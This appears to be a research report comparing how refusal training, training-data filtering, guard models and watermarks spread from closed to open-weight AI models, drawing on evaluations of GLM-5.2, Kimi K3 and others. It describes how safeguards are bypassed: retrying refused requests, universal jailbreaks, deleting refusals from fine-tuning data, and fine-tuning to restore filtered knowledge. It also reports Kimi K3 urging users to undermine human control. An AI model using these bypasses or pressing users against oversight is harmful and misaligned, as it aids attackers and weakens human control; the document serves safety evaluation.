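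GLM-5.2 did far worse on tasks where it worked as an agent, using software tools over many steps. CAISI gave it ten tasks from ExploitBench, the test built on known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, and counted how many messages each model completed, up to 300, before it refused or its provider blocked it. GLM-5.2 never refused. The tasks include no stated criminal purpose, and a professional tester might well request the same work. The most likely explanation is that Z.AI trained the model to react more to the wording of a request than to what the work would produce.

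In biology, GLM-5.2 answered fewer sensitive questions than the other Chinese models in the comparison, but many more than the US models, and its answers held more relevant detail. CAISI graded whether the models complied and how much they wrote, but did not check whether the answers were correct, so some of the detail could be wrong. The test is therefore a better measure of how many sensitive questions the models refuse than of how dangerous their answers are.

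The nonprofit SaferAI got worse results for GLM-5.2 than CAISI did. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, which relays a TechCrunch story, GLM-5.2 refused none of SaferAI's offensive-hacking or dual-use biology tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI could not finish the hacking benchmark on it. The prompts probably explain the difference from CAISI's result. Dual-use tasks also have legitimate purposes, and GLM-5.2's refusals in CAISI's hacking tests came when the request stated a malicious purpose. If SaferAI sent its tasks to Z.AI's own hosted service, the finding is worse for Z.AI, because a company can protect its hosted service with classifiers and monitoring that don't come with the downloaded model.

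### Other open-weight models

Moonshot's Kimi K3 had the same gap. The British and American institutes tested it together in July 2026, before Moonshot released the weights, and reported in their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) that its safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploits or offensive operations. In one of ten attempts, it completed all 32 steps of the simulated attack on a company network. The missing refusals mattered because Kimi K3 could sometimes carry out a full attack on a small, weakly defended network.

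AISI, the British institute, found that its tests of open-weight models were "largely unimpeded by safeguards". DeepSeek's V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, mainly in reverse engineering (working out how a program functions without its source code), but the testers got past this by asking again a few times. Repetition works whenever refusals are partly random. If a model refuses a request with probability *q* on each independent attempt, it refuses *k* times in a row with probability *q*^*k*. With *q* = 0.6, the chance that it refuses all of five attempts is about 8%. A closed provider can notice someone repeating a forbidden request and close the account, but a person running V4-Pro on a private machine can repeat it indefinitely.

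Baptista and Chen reported in August 2026 that Z.AI said it had trained its next model, GLM-5.3, to reject malicious tasks, and had added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work. Z.AI said these would still allow bug-fixing, teaching and authorised security testing. In September, Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic used what they described as simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests, depending on the technique. The same attacks failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic sells a competing product and ran the comparison itself, but the result fits what the government institutes had found in GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3.

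Broader refusals would also have drawbacks. SiliconANGLE's *Hugging Face uses open-weights Z.ai GLM 5.2 to battle attacker* (2026) reported that in July 2026 the model-sharing company Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to defend itself after a commercial frontier model had refused to help. Defenders and attackers ask for much the same analysis, so refusals that hinder attackers also hinder defenders. Some of the gaps in refusals that CAISI recorded therefore help legitimate users. But Henry Papadatos of SaferAI, quoted in The Next Web, thinks attackers gain more from such models because they change tactics faster than a hospital can.

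### Comparing weights with whole services

For its comparison, CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 and ran it on its own servers with no added safeguards. It reached the US models through cloud services, with whatever classifiers their developers had configured for the public. When a US model stopped partway through an exploit task, the cause could have been its training or a classifier, so the comparison does not isolate differences in refusal training.

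This comparison matches how people access each model, so it is a sensible way to learn what an attacker can get, but it is much less useful for finding out whether refusal training has spread. CAISI acknowledges that tests through Z.AI's own service could have given different results, especially for safeguards.

CAISI's capability tests help separate the two causes, because CAISI switched off the US models' system-level safeguards but left their trained refusals intact. Under those conditions, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview all scored far higher than GLM-5.2 on ExploitBench. A model that consistently refused to develop exploits could not have scored that well. These models may still have declined some tasks, since the scores don't count refusals. But closed models' trained refusals also seem to let through a good deal of exploit development, and the classifiers around the models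 seem to do much of the blocking.

If so, GLM-5.2's ten out of ten on exploit development is weak evidence of a failure to copy refusal training, because Z.AI may have copied most of the refusal training there was to copy. No equivalent test is available for biology. CAISI did not publish results for its sensitive questions on US models without classifiers, so the gap there could come from the training, the classifiers or both. The same doubt applies to Anthropic's comparison of GLM-5.3 with "safeguarded" Claude models.

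The joint test of Kimi K3 cannot settle the question either, because the institutes again switched off the US models' system-level safeguards, this time to measure the models' full ability, and did not publish how often those models refused.

### Where open-weight models match or beat closed ones

GLM-5.2 did well against agent hijacking, a form of prompt injection. CAISI tested the model in a simulated office, with attacks planted in emails, calendar entries and documents. It used 31 public attacks and four malicious goals, and kept the best attack for each combination of model, goal and hiding place. None of them hijacked GLM-5.2. CAISI then used an automated system to search for new attacks tailored to each model. GLM-5.2 withstood more rounds than the other open-weight models, but fewer than the US closed models. The automated search covered only one goal and one hiding place, so the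 evidence for this ranking is weaker than the evidence from the public attacks that GLM-5.2 has basic resistance to hijacking.

Z.AI thus came closest to the closed models on the safeguard that its own customers have most reason to pay for.

Refusals also vary widely among closed models. In *A Safety Report on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro...*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran the same tests on four closed language models and one open-weight model, Alibaba's Qwen3-VL. The scores are percentages, and higher is safer.

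| Model | Standard benchmarks | Under jailbreak attack | 18 languages | Regulatory compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 (closed) | 91.6 | 54.3 | 77.5 | 90.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (closed) | 88.1 | 41.2 | 67.0 | 73.5 |
| Doubao 1.8 (closed) | 82.1 | 31.4 | 51.8 | 64.6 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast (closed) | 66.6 | 46.4 | 46.0 | 46.0 |
| Qwen3-VL (open-weight) | 80.2 | 33.4 | 64.0 | 77.1 |

Qwen3-VL falls within the range of the closed models in every column. It beats xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast in three of the four, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro on compliance, which covers the rules of several regulators. On this evidence, OpenAI trains better refusals than open-weight developers do, and xAI does not. One open-weight model is a small sample, but these results are hard to reconcile with the idea that closed developers as a group train better refusals.

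Qwen3-VL is weakest against jailbreak attacks. Ma and colleagues suggest that Alibaba trained the model to follow explicit, codified rules, and that it struggles when an attacker disguises the request. CAISI found a similar pattern in GLM-5.2, which was good at refusing plainly worded malicious requests but refused few subtler ones. But ByteDance's closed model, Doubao 1.8, did slightly worse than Qwen3-VL under attack, and even GPT-5.2's score under attack was more than a third below its standard score.

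Other testers have found weaknesses in closed models too. According to The Next Web, the nonprofit FAR.AI found hundreds of universal jailbreaks (prompts that work across many kinds of harmful request) in Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. AISI's review of trends says it has found universal jailbreaks in every system it has tested. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) says that sophisticated attackers succeed about half the time when they have ten attempts. If the attempts were independent, each would succeed about 7% of the time, since 1 − 0.93¹⁰ ≈ 0.52. A 7% failure rate looks good in benchmark results, but it gives little protection against an attacker who keeps trying.

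### No published series gives a lag in safety

The lag between open-weight and closed models could be measured for refusals as it is for performance, using a safety test instead of a capability test. Nobody seems to have published such a figure, and no existing series of scores makes it easy to compute.

Concordia AI comes closest. Its Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform covers models from 15 developers, open-weight and closed, in hacking, biology, chemistry and loss of control. The organisation's summary of the first report, for the third quarter of 2025, is *10 key insights from the frontier ai risk monitoring*. It found open-weight and closed models about level on safety outside biology, where the open-weight ones scored notably lower. (Concordia AI later wrote a risk framework with Z.AI, so it is not a wholly detached judge of Chinese developers, though this report predates that framework.)

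Few models, open-weight or closed, refused harmful requests reliably. On one set of harmful biology questions, only 15% of models refused more than 80% of the time, and 35% refused less than 20% of the time. On a chemistry set, 30% of models refused more than 80% of the time, and refusal rates had barely improved in a year. Against 31 jailbreak methods, only the Claude and GPT families stayed above 80 points in every test. On Concordia AI's risk index, DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen and MiniMax, which all publish weights, first became riskier and then safer in hacking, biology and chemistry. The index combines what a model can do with how safely it behaves, so it does not measure refusals alone.

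These figures are averages and shares over many models, but calculating a lag requires each model's score and release date. Later reports update the platform's results but don't give a lag either. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* newsletter reported in May 2026 that misuse safeguards were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated. In August it reported that risk indices had risen severalfold. The August update came with a new version of the platform, so combining the old and new scores would first require checking that the method had not changed.

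The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), in its third edition, has a panel of experts grade eight companies from A+ to F. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind kept the top three places. A company's grade depends on its governance and planning as well as its models, so it doesn't show when a model reached a given standard of refusal. AISI does measure safeguards over time. It found that experts needed 40 times as much effort to find a biological jailbreak in one model as in another released six months earlier. To estimate the lag between closed and open-weight models, AISI would have to repeat the exercise on a series of open-weight models.

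CAISI's biology result does set a lower limit on the lag if the comparison included Claude Opus 4.6, the oldest US model in CAISI's safeguard tests. In that case, GLM-5.2 was at least 4.3 months behind (the time between the two releases) in the range of questions it refused. The lag could be much longer, because CAISI did not test older closed models to find one that did equally badly. Even this limit comes from comparing bare weights with a complete service.

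The idea of a safety lag also has a problem that better data would not solve. A model can get a perfect refusal score by refusing everything, which would not earn it a high capability score. In 2023, Llama 2-Chat with Meta's original system prompt fully refused 38% of the 250 safe prompts in XSTest, a test for excessive refusals. The prompts included a question about how to kill a Python process (that is, stop a running program).

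If refusals were the only measure, a 2023 model that refused too readily could outscore a capable 2026 model, and the measured lag would be three years. A usable comparison over time would have to report both how often models refuse harmful requests and how often they answer harmless ones. It would count an open-weight model as having caught up with a closed one only when it matched the closed model on both.

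### Whether distillation carries refusals across

Distillation can also give a model refusals that its developer never set out to train. The new model (the student) learns to give a high probability to the original model's (the teacher's) answer *y* for each prompt *x* by minimising

−log π(*y*|*x*),

added up over the whole collection. If the collection contains harmful requests and the teacher's refusals, the student learns to refuse. If it contains only programming problems and their solutions, nothing in this sum rewards a refusal.

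Early open-weight chatbots picked up refusals in the first way. In March 2023 the academic developers of Vicuna fine-tuned LLaMA on conversations that people had shared from ChatGPT, which included ChatGPT saying what it could not do "as an AI language model". In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, from May 2023, Gudibande and colleagues found that models trained on ChatGPT's outputs wrote less toxic text than the LLaMA models they started from. They gained little factual ability, so in that case ChatGPT's manner transferred more readily than its knowledge. Some users disliked the refusals. In the same month the developer Eric Hartford began to publish "uncensored" chatbots, which he made by deleting the refusals from the training conversations and repeating the fine-tuning.

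Hartford removed refusals on purpose, but ordinary data selection can also remove them. In January 2025, DeepSeek made its small reasoning models by fine-tuning Qwen and Llama models on about 800,000 of its own models' outputs. For the reasoning portion, it kept only correct answers. A refusal is never the correct answer to a mathematics problem, so this filter selects against refusals. Zhou and colleagues, in *The Hidden Risks of Large Reasoning Models* (2025), found that the distilled Llama model was less safe than the Llama model DeepSeek started with. The distilled model was better at reasoning but had lost some of the refusals that Meta had trained into the original.

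Refusals could conceivably also pass through unrelated data. In experiments on "subliminal learning" from July 2025, Cloud and colleagues gave a model a trait, such as a fondness for owls, and had it write lists of numbers. They filtered the lists and fine-tuned a second model on them, and it acquired the trait. A tendency to give harmful answers also spread this way. But the effect largely disappeared when the two models had started from different base models. As far as anyone outside the companies knows, Claude and Kimi do not share a base model, so any refusals that Moonshot took from Claude would almost certainly have been visible in the data.

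In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic alleged that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed over 13 million to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic argued that models distilled this way are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards.

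The experiments on distillation make that plausible, given what Anthropic says the companies wanted. Anthropic lists agentic reasoning, tool use, coding and computer vision among Moonshot's targets, and such requests would produce few refusals to copy. Anthropic says DeepSeek also had Claude write acceptable alternatives to politically sensitive questions, probably to train its own models to steer away from censored subjects. If so, DeepSeek was using a closed model to train a kind of refusal, though not one Anthropic would count as a safeguard.

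In July 2026 the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on the best outputs of Anthropic's Fable model. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* connects this accusation with the model's uneven results. Kimi K3 did well on general benchmarks but scored only 32% on ExploitBench, against an average of 76% for the leading US models. Anthropic's classifiers block advanced requests for offensive hacking, so a collection of Claude's answers would contain plenty of programming but very few exploits, and a model trained on it would show the same imbalance. On this hypothesis, a closed developer's classifiers limited what an open-weight model could do, although the safety technique itself did not spread.

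Ordinary delay explains the scores about as well. Strong exploit-building appeared in closed models only three months before Moonshot released Kimi K3. AISI puts the usual lag at four to seven months, so Kimi K3 would have been early if it had matched those models. GLM-5.2 scored lower still, at 24% in the same comparison. Kimi K3.1 Pro had largely caught up by November, so Claude's classifiers could have delayed Moonshot by a few months at most.

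## Filtering training data, and filtering inputs and outputs

Training a model to refuse harmful requests doesn't remove the knowledge needed to fulfill them. Developers can also limit harm by filtering the training data, which keeps dangerous knowledge out of the weights, or by filtering inputs and outputs, which works only if whoever hosts the model turns it on.

Both techniques have reached open-weight developers, but mostly took longer to do so than the two to nine months that successful capability techniques took. Filtering text about weapons out of training data took about 15 months to spread from a closed model to an open-weight one, both made by OpenAI. Downloadable guard models, which filter inputs and outputs, appeared about 16 months after OpenAI offered a hosted equivalent, and nobody knows how many hosts run them.

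### How developers filter training data

To filter training data, a developer first chooses a subject to remove, such as methods for making a virus more infectious. It builds a classifier that scores each document for that subject, deletes the documents that score above a threshold, and trains the model on the rest. It then tests whether the model lacks the targeted knowledge but still has related harmless knowledge, such as ordinary biology.

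*Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes the trade-off in setting a filter's threshold: a developer either leaves some dangerous text in the data or loses text that would have made the model generally more useful. The trade-off is worse when dangerous documents are rare. Suppose that 1,000 of a million documents are dangerous, and that a filter catches 95% of them but wrongly flags 5% of the others. It removes 950 dangerous documents and 49,950 harmless ones, and the model still trains on the 50 it missed. The researchers instead confine knowledge of the dangerous subject to a chosen set of weights during training, and the developer can then delete those weights. In their experiments, this removed the knowledge better than filtering did when some labels were wrong.

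Data filtering is also harder to adopt than refusal training. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out that it takes a lot of computing power, large datasets and access to the training process. Input and output filtering needs no training of the main model. The academics who built STAR-1 could add refusals to existing open-weight models with a thousand examples, but they could not have applied data filtering to those models, which had already learned from the unfiltered data. Only a developer that does all or a large part of a model's training can use data filtering.

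### From image models to gpt-oss

Open-weight developers filtered offensive material out of their training data before closed developers are known to have done so. Google trained T5, an open-weight language model from October 2019, on web text from which it had removed every page containing a word on a list of obscenities. In December 2021, OpenAI described an image generator called GLIDE but published the weights of only a smaller version, which it had trained without pictures of people, violence or hate symbols. OpenAI's closed DALL-E 2, also trained on filtered data, followed four months later.

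The best-known case is Stable Diffusion 2.0, an open-weight image generator that Stability AI released in November 2022. Stability AI had removed every training image that a classifier rated more than 10% likely to be sexually explicit. Many users complained angrily that the new version drew human bodies badly, would not produce nudes and no longer imitated artists by name. The last complaint probably had more to do with a new component for reading prompts than with the filter. Stability AI raised the threshold to 98% for version 2.1, released two weeks later, because the original filter had also removed many harmless pictures of people.

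Many users kept using version 1.5, which had no such filter and was already on their computers. Stability AI could not withdraw it, so the new filter offered protection only to the extent that people chose to upgrade.

GPT-4, from March 2023, is the earliest closed model confirmed to have had its training text filtered for safety. According to *Dolma* (2024), a paper about an open training dataset, OpenAI used word lists and purpose-built classifiers to remove documents that broke its usage policies, including erotic content.

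Filtering against weapons came later, from a closed developer. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) lists chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) material among the content that OpenAI filtered out of the model's training data. OpenAI did this partly with its Moderation API, which other companies use to check users' messages. It did most of its effective testing and mitigation after pre-training because it thought data filtering alone could not address harms that depend on context.

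| Material removed | First known closed use | First known open-weight use |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual or obscene text | March 2023 (OpenAI's GPT-4) | October 2019 (Google's T5) |
| Violent images | April 2022 (OpenAI's DALL-E 2) | December 2021 (OpenAI's small GLIDE) |
| CBRN weapons text | May 2024 (OpenAI's GPT-4o) | August 2025 (OpenAI's gpt-oss) |
| Hacking material | Not disclosed | October 2026 (Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro) |

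The dates for closed models are probably too late, because closed developers disclose little about their data. The lag in CBRN filtering also occurred within one company. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) states that the company reused GPT-4o's filters, so no knowledge had to pass between competitors.

Filtering may not have done much for gpt-oss either. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) cites a study by Wallace and colleagues that found it ineffective for that model. Casper and colleagues think the results may depend on the details of how a developer filters, but model cards often leave out how much data the developer removed.

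Other developers filter too, though usually for less specific harms. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, write that most frontier labs use basic data filtering for safety, and their examples include Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama 3, both open-weight. But a developer's filters may not cover weapons. In November 2026, the American company Reflection AI released Beam, an open-weight model with 501 billion parameters. The company filtered out sexual content and personal data, but its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) leaves filters for individual kinds of harm to future work. It relied on refusals instead, and reports that Beam refuses or redirects 88.9% of harmful requests.

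Anthropic published its own experiments in August 2025. Its researchers used a classifier to remove text about CBRN weapons and trained models from scratch on what was left. The filter lowered scores on a test of harmful knowledge by 33% relative to random guessing, without a noticeable loss of useful abilities. The 33% refers only to the part of the score above guessing. If an unfiltered model scored 34% on a test with four options per question, where guessing gets 25%, a cut of a third would bring it down to 31%. The experiments therefore didn't show that the filtered models were ignorant of the subject.

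### What "Deep Ignorance" tested

In the same month, AISI and EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group that publishes open models, released a much more detailed study, *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025). It noted that several large developers had mentioned filtering harmful data, but none had said precisely what they removed or how they judged the result. The researchers examined whether filtering could protect a model from people who have its weights and want to retrain it.

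The filter worked in two stages. A language model first extracted key terms from 24,453 documents on dual-use biology, and a simple program searched the training data for them. Over 90% of the training documents contained too few of these terms to need further review. A small classifier, trained on about 198,000 labelled documents, then selected which of the rest to remove. Running the classifier took less than 1% of the computation used to train the model, because it processed so few documents.

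The researchers then trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters, each on 550 billion tokens. They trained one on unfiltered data. For the model with the strongest filter, they skipped the classifier and removed every document that the key terms had flagged, which was 8.4% of the pre-training documents and 9.4% of those in a shorter final stage. Using the classifier in that final stage cut the share removed to 5.0%, so it classified nearly half of the flagged documents as harmless.

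The researchers measured dangerous knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test of biology knowledge that is harmless in itself but related to what a weapon-maker would need. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the original test, compared with 25% for random guessing. They therefore dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and made a second version in which the model rates each possible answer without seeing the others.

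On this second version, the filtered models did no better than chance, and filtering did not reduce their general knowledge. On the multiple-choice version, they scored lower than the unfiltered model, but filtering worked slightly less well than circuit breaking, a form of post-training that disrupts a model's processing of a chosen subject.

The large difference appeared when the researchers attacked the weights by fine-tuning each model for 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of the kind of biology text that the filter had removed. The filtered models resisted more than ten times as much of this training as post-training safeguards had. Fine-tuning on harmless Wikipedia articles also quickly undid circuit breaking, but it did not increase the filtered models' knowledge of the removed material.

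The attack was small in absolute terms. It took about 17 hours on two chips and used 305 million tokens, equal to less than 0.06% of the model's original training data. An attacker who can do this can easily do more. O'Brien and colleagues think the main obstacle would be getting good data, since WMDP cost over $200,000 to make. But that included writing the test questions, so an attacker who needed only the documents might pay much less.

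The filtered models could also use dangerous information supplied in the prompt, and they answered questions about a paper well when the researchers included its abstract. Adding circuit breaking stopped this, but no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and gave it the relevant text. This weakness matters more for a model with a search tool, though anyone who can find the papers with such a tool could also read them without the model.

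The same weakness could be useful to a closed provider. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a provider could filter the model's training data and then connect the model to a database of sensitive biology for trusted users only. An open-weight developer can't restrict access this way, because it can't control who gives the model sensitive text.

The researchers also had Claude write false versions of the biology documents and mixed them into the training data, hoping to teach the model errors as well as withhold the facts. This failed and often increased the filtered models' scores, perhaps because text that merely sounded like biology helped them guess.

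These models were small and weak by 2025 standards, and they were not chatbots. The study covered one subject and used multiple-choice tests. It is good evidence that filtered knowledge is hard to put back, but these limits make it only weak evidence that a filtered frontier model would be useless to someone planning an attack.

### Knowledge is easier to filter than behaviour

The main open question is whether the result extends to larger models, and the available evidence is encouraging. Rathi, who works at Anthropic, and Radford trained models of up to 1.8 billion parameters and tried to remove medical knowledge, which they used as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They filtered individual tokens as well as whole documents, so a harmless article could stay in the data without its few medical sentences.

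The largest token-filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7000 of the computation. With whole-document filtering, the fraction was about 1/30. Both kinds of filtering had more effect on larger models. If that trend continued to frontier scale, filtering would have the most effect on the most capable models, but the models tested had at most 1.8 billion parameters, far fewer than Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion.

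Filtering training data seems to work much less well against bad behaviour than against unwanted knowledge. Other researchers removed toxic text from training data, and some of their models became easier to attack in certain ways, even after safety training. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that the difference arises because a model needs specific facts found in few documents to explain a laboratory method, but can pick up rudeness or a willingness to help criminals from almost anything. A model may also need some examples of harmful text to recognise what it should refuse. Rathi and Radford found no such problem when they filtered out medical knowledge. Their token-filtered models learned to refuse medical questions better than the unfiltered model did.

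Offensive hacking falls between these cases because writing an exploit takes some specialist knowledge but also a lot of ordinary programming skill, which no developer wants to remove. Casper and colleagues listed hacking as an area where nobody yet knew how well data filtering would work, and seven months later Moonshot published a measurement.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026 and published the weights in November. Its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as a version of Kimi K3 with much more post-training. During that work, the company noticed that the model was getting steadily better at finding and exploiting software flaws. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, reports that Moonshot attributed some of this skill to security material in the general data for mid-training, a stage between pre-training and post-training, and some to security tasks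 it had included in the reinforcement learning.

Moonshot removed the security data from both stages for the open release and kept the general programming tasks. It then compared this model with a version trained on all the data, using an unpublished in-house test based on recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. The model received the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and had three attempts to make the program run code of the model's choosing.

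| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| K3.1 Pro, without filtering | 90.5% |
| K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |

The extra training raised the score by 57.2 points, and filtering reduced that gain by 9.5 points, or about a sixth. The released model is therefore far better at writing exploits than the model it replaced.

This calculation probably understates the effect of the filter, because three attempts per task push strong models towards the top of the scale. If every task were equally hard and a model solved it with probability *p* on each independent attempt, it would solve

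1 − (1 − *p*)³

of the tasks. The three scores would then correspond to success rates of about 13%, 54% and 43% per attempt, and filtering would have cancelled more than a quarter of the gain. Real tasks differ in difficulty, so these rates are only illustrative. But the people who worry Moonshot are not limited to three attempts, and each further attempt would narrow the difference between the two builds.

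AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reported that Moonshot says its policy is to avoid releasing open weights that "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". According to Maier, Moonshot believes K3.1 Pro meets this standard because closed models released at least three months earlier are still better at hacking. Moonshot also says that open models help organisations check their own software, including old code that nobody has examined for security flaws in years.

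This kind of standard sets no fixed limit, because the permitted level of hacking skill rises whenever a closed developer releases a stronger model. It is also easy to meet, since AISI estimates a four-to-seven-month lag in hacking ability and a three-month margin would therefore have blocked few earlier releases. Competing open-weight models reduce the benefit further. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that, by Moonshot's own count, DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash scored 85.7% on the same test. Filtering therefore moved K3.1 Pro from above V4.1-Flash to below it, but an attacker could download V4.1-Flash instead.

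Independent testing suggests that the released model kept plenty of ability, since it matched Claude Mythos 5 on the new cyber ranges. AISI calls it the first open-weight model to reach that level, though neither model completed the hardest range. AISI did not have the unfiltered build, so its results cannot show whether filtering made the model worse at attacking networks as well as at writing exploits.

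Moonshot does not appear to have tested whether someone could restore the lost skill by fine-tuning the public weights on security data. This would probably be easier than in *Deep Ignorance*, where the models had never been trained on most of the removed material. K3.1 Pro started from Kimi K3, and Moonshot filtered only the data for the later training, so whatever K3 had learned about hacking in pre-training was still there. K3's weights had also been public since July.

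The company also does not seem to have published a measure of how much less useful the filter made the model to defenders. A model that is worse at exploiting flaws may also be worse at finding and fixing them, and with both builds available, this would have been simple to test.

Despite these gaps, Moonshot's comparison of the same model with and without filtering is unusual, as neither OpenAI nor Google has published one for a frontier model. It shows a large open-weight developer voluntarily using a safety technique on a subject where no closed developer has confirmed using it. About a week before the announcement, China had proposed export controls on some AI hacking tools. This may have given Moonshot another reason to publicise the filter, though a week is too short to retrain such a model in response.

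### Guard models and private classifiers

A guard model gives each user message a score, and the host's software blocks the message if the score is too high. The guard can also score the main model's answer, either as the model writes it or afterward. A host can add, adjust or remove the guard in minutes without changing the main model.

OpenAI offered a free hosted tool of this kind, its Moderation API, in August 2022. Meta's Llama Guard, released in December 2023, was the first widely used downloadable guard for chatbots. Meta fine-tuned a small Llama 2 model on about 14,000 labelled prompts and answers to make it. Llama Guard sorted text into six kinds of harm, including violence, criminal planning and self-harm, and users could change the list by editing its instructions.

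Alibaba's Qwen3Guard, a later guard model released in September 2025, works in 119 languages and has a middle label, "controversial", for text that some hosts would allow and others would not. One version checks an answer token by token, so a host can stop the answer partway. Its categories include politically sensitive topics, so two hosts that both run a guard model may block quite different things.

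In October 2025, OpenAI published gpt-oss-safeguard, which reads the host's written policy and reasons about whether a message breaks it, so the host can change the rules without retraining anything. OpenAI said it used a similar tool internally, making this another case of a closed developer publishing its own method. It also warned that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples could still do better. Mistral's Shieldstral, released in 2026, checks both text and images against rules in plain language. According to The Next Web, Mistral claims that it performs as well as models seven times its size.

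Closed developers keep their most important classifiers private. Anthropic described one system, Constitutional Classifiers, in February 2025. It wrote a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content, had a language model generate examples of each, and trained classifiers for inputs and outputs on those examples. In Anthropic's tests, the share of jailbreak attempts that succeeded fell from 86% to 4.4%. The system refused an extra 0.38% of ordinary requests and used about 24% more computation. In May 2025, Anthropic added classifiers of this kind to Claude Opus 4 to block help with CBRN weapons. It has since reduced the computation they need, partly by adding probes that read the model's internal activity.

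Open-weight developers could build something similar from Anthropic's paper, but they don't have access to the trained classifiers or their data. Keeping a classifier private makes it harder to attack, because an attacker who could download it could test thousands of prompts in private and send only the ones that passed. Secrecy also prevents outsiders from comparing private classifiers with Qwen3Guard or gpt-oss-safeguard on equal terms. Rathi and Radford cite jailbreaks that got past private classifiers and took few resources to find.

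When dangerous requests are rare, even a guard that wrongly blocks only 0.38% of harmless requests can block far more harmless requests than dangerous ones. If ten in every million requests are dangerous and the guard catches all of them, it also blocks about 3,800 harmless ones. A company that fears being linked to a weapon may accept this, but a small host that rents out somebody else's model has less reason to.

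### Who runs the filters

No one has published a count of how many deployments of open-weight models run a guard model, and such a count would be difficult to make because people who run a model on their own machines don't report it to anyone. Download counts are a poor substitute. Casper and colleagues put gpt-oss-120b at over three million downloads a month, but automated systems download the same files repeatedly, and a downloaded guard model may never be run.

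*Kimi K3 Safety Audit* (Agarwal, 2026) shows how much the choice of host can matter. In August 2026, the audit tested the model on Moonshot's own service, with the company's filter running, and on Together AI, a cloud company that hosted the official weights without a filter. Both received prompts from XSTest, which pairs harmless but alarming-sounding questions with dangerous ones.

| Kimi K3 hosted by | Unsafe requests refused | Harmless requests refused |
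|---|---|---|
| Moonshot, with a filter | 98% | 70% |
| Together AI, without a filter | 86.5% | 4% |

If the model itself behaved the same on both services, Moonshot's filter stopped about 85% of the unsafe requests that the model would have answered (1 − 2/13.5), but also 69% of the harmless ones (1 − 30/96). The filter would block a much smaller share of ordinary users' harmless requests, because XSTest's harmless questions are meant to confuse a filter.

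Agarwal acknowledges a serious flaw in the comparison. Kimi K3 reasoned before answering on Moonshot's service but not on Together AI's, so the filter may not explain the whole difference. The filter is clearly the main cause for harmless requests, because most of them got an empty answer instead of a refusal written by the model. The cause is much less clear for other results. The model tried to persuade users to undermine human control in 7% of cases on Moonshot's service and 95% on Together AI's, and reasoning could account for much of that gap. The audit's appendix also lists different XSTest figures (44% and 98%) without explanation, so the exact percentages deserve some caution.

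A closed model in the same audit had a similar problem. Agarwal put the questions from WMDP-Bio, the test used in *Deep Ignorance*, to several models. Anthropic's service blocked 757 of the 1,273 questions (59%) for Claude Sonnet 4.6, and Moonshot's service returned empty responses to 93%. The questions are harmless by design, so both filters were blocking far too much, and Moonshot's was stricter. An open-weight developer can therefore filter its own service at least as heavily as a closed developer does, but other hosts offer the same weights without a filter.

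The closed services also acted against accounts. OpenAI did not block the individual test questions, but it later revoked Agarwal's access key for prohibited biological use. Revoking keys would slow down a malicious user, but it also hinders people who test models for safety.

Agarwal's method could provide part of the missing count. A researcher could send the same harmless but suspicious-sounding prompts to every company that hosts a popular open-weight model, with the same reasoning settings, and compare the answers with those the model gives when run without filters. This would show which commercial hosts filter, but not whether people who run the model on their own machines do.

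## Watermarks and other marks on AI-generated content

Open-weight image models had invisible watermarks before closed ones are known to have had them. The code released with the first public version of Stable Diffusion, in August 2022, watermarked every image by default. Google announced SynthID, its watermark for generated images, a year later. But most products that use open-weight image models lack the watermark, because it comes from the code around the model, not the weights.

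Closed developers were the first to watermark text. Google has watermarked Gemini's answers since 2024, and Anthropic announced in August 2026 that new Claude models would watermark their text too. No large open-weight developer seems to have released a chat model with a text watermark built into its weights.

### Who makes each kind of mark

A visible label is a logo, icon or line of text telling people that AI made the content. The company that runs the app usually adds it.

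Signed metadata is a note in the file that records which software made the content. The main standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), whose steering committee includes Google, OpenAI and Sony. The host signs the note with a private key, so anyone can check that nobody has altered it. But anyone can delete the note, and social media sites often delete it automatically from uploaded pictures. An open-weight developer can't safely include its signing key in a download, because everyone with the files could then sign anything in the developer's name.

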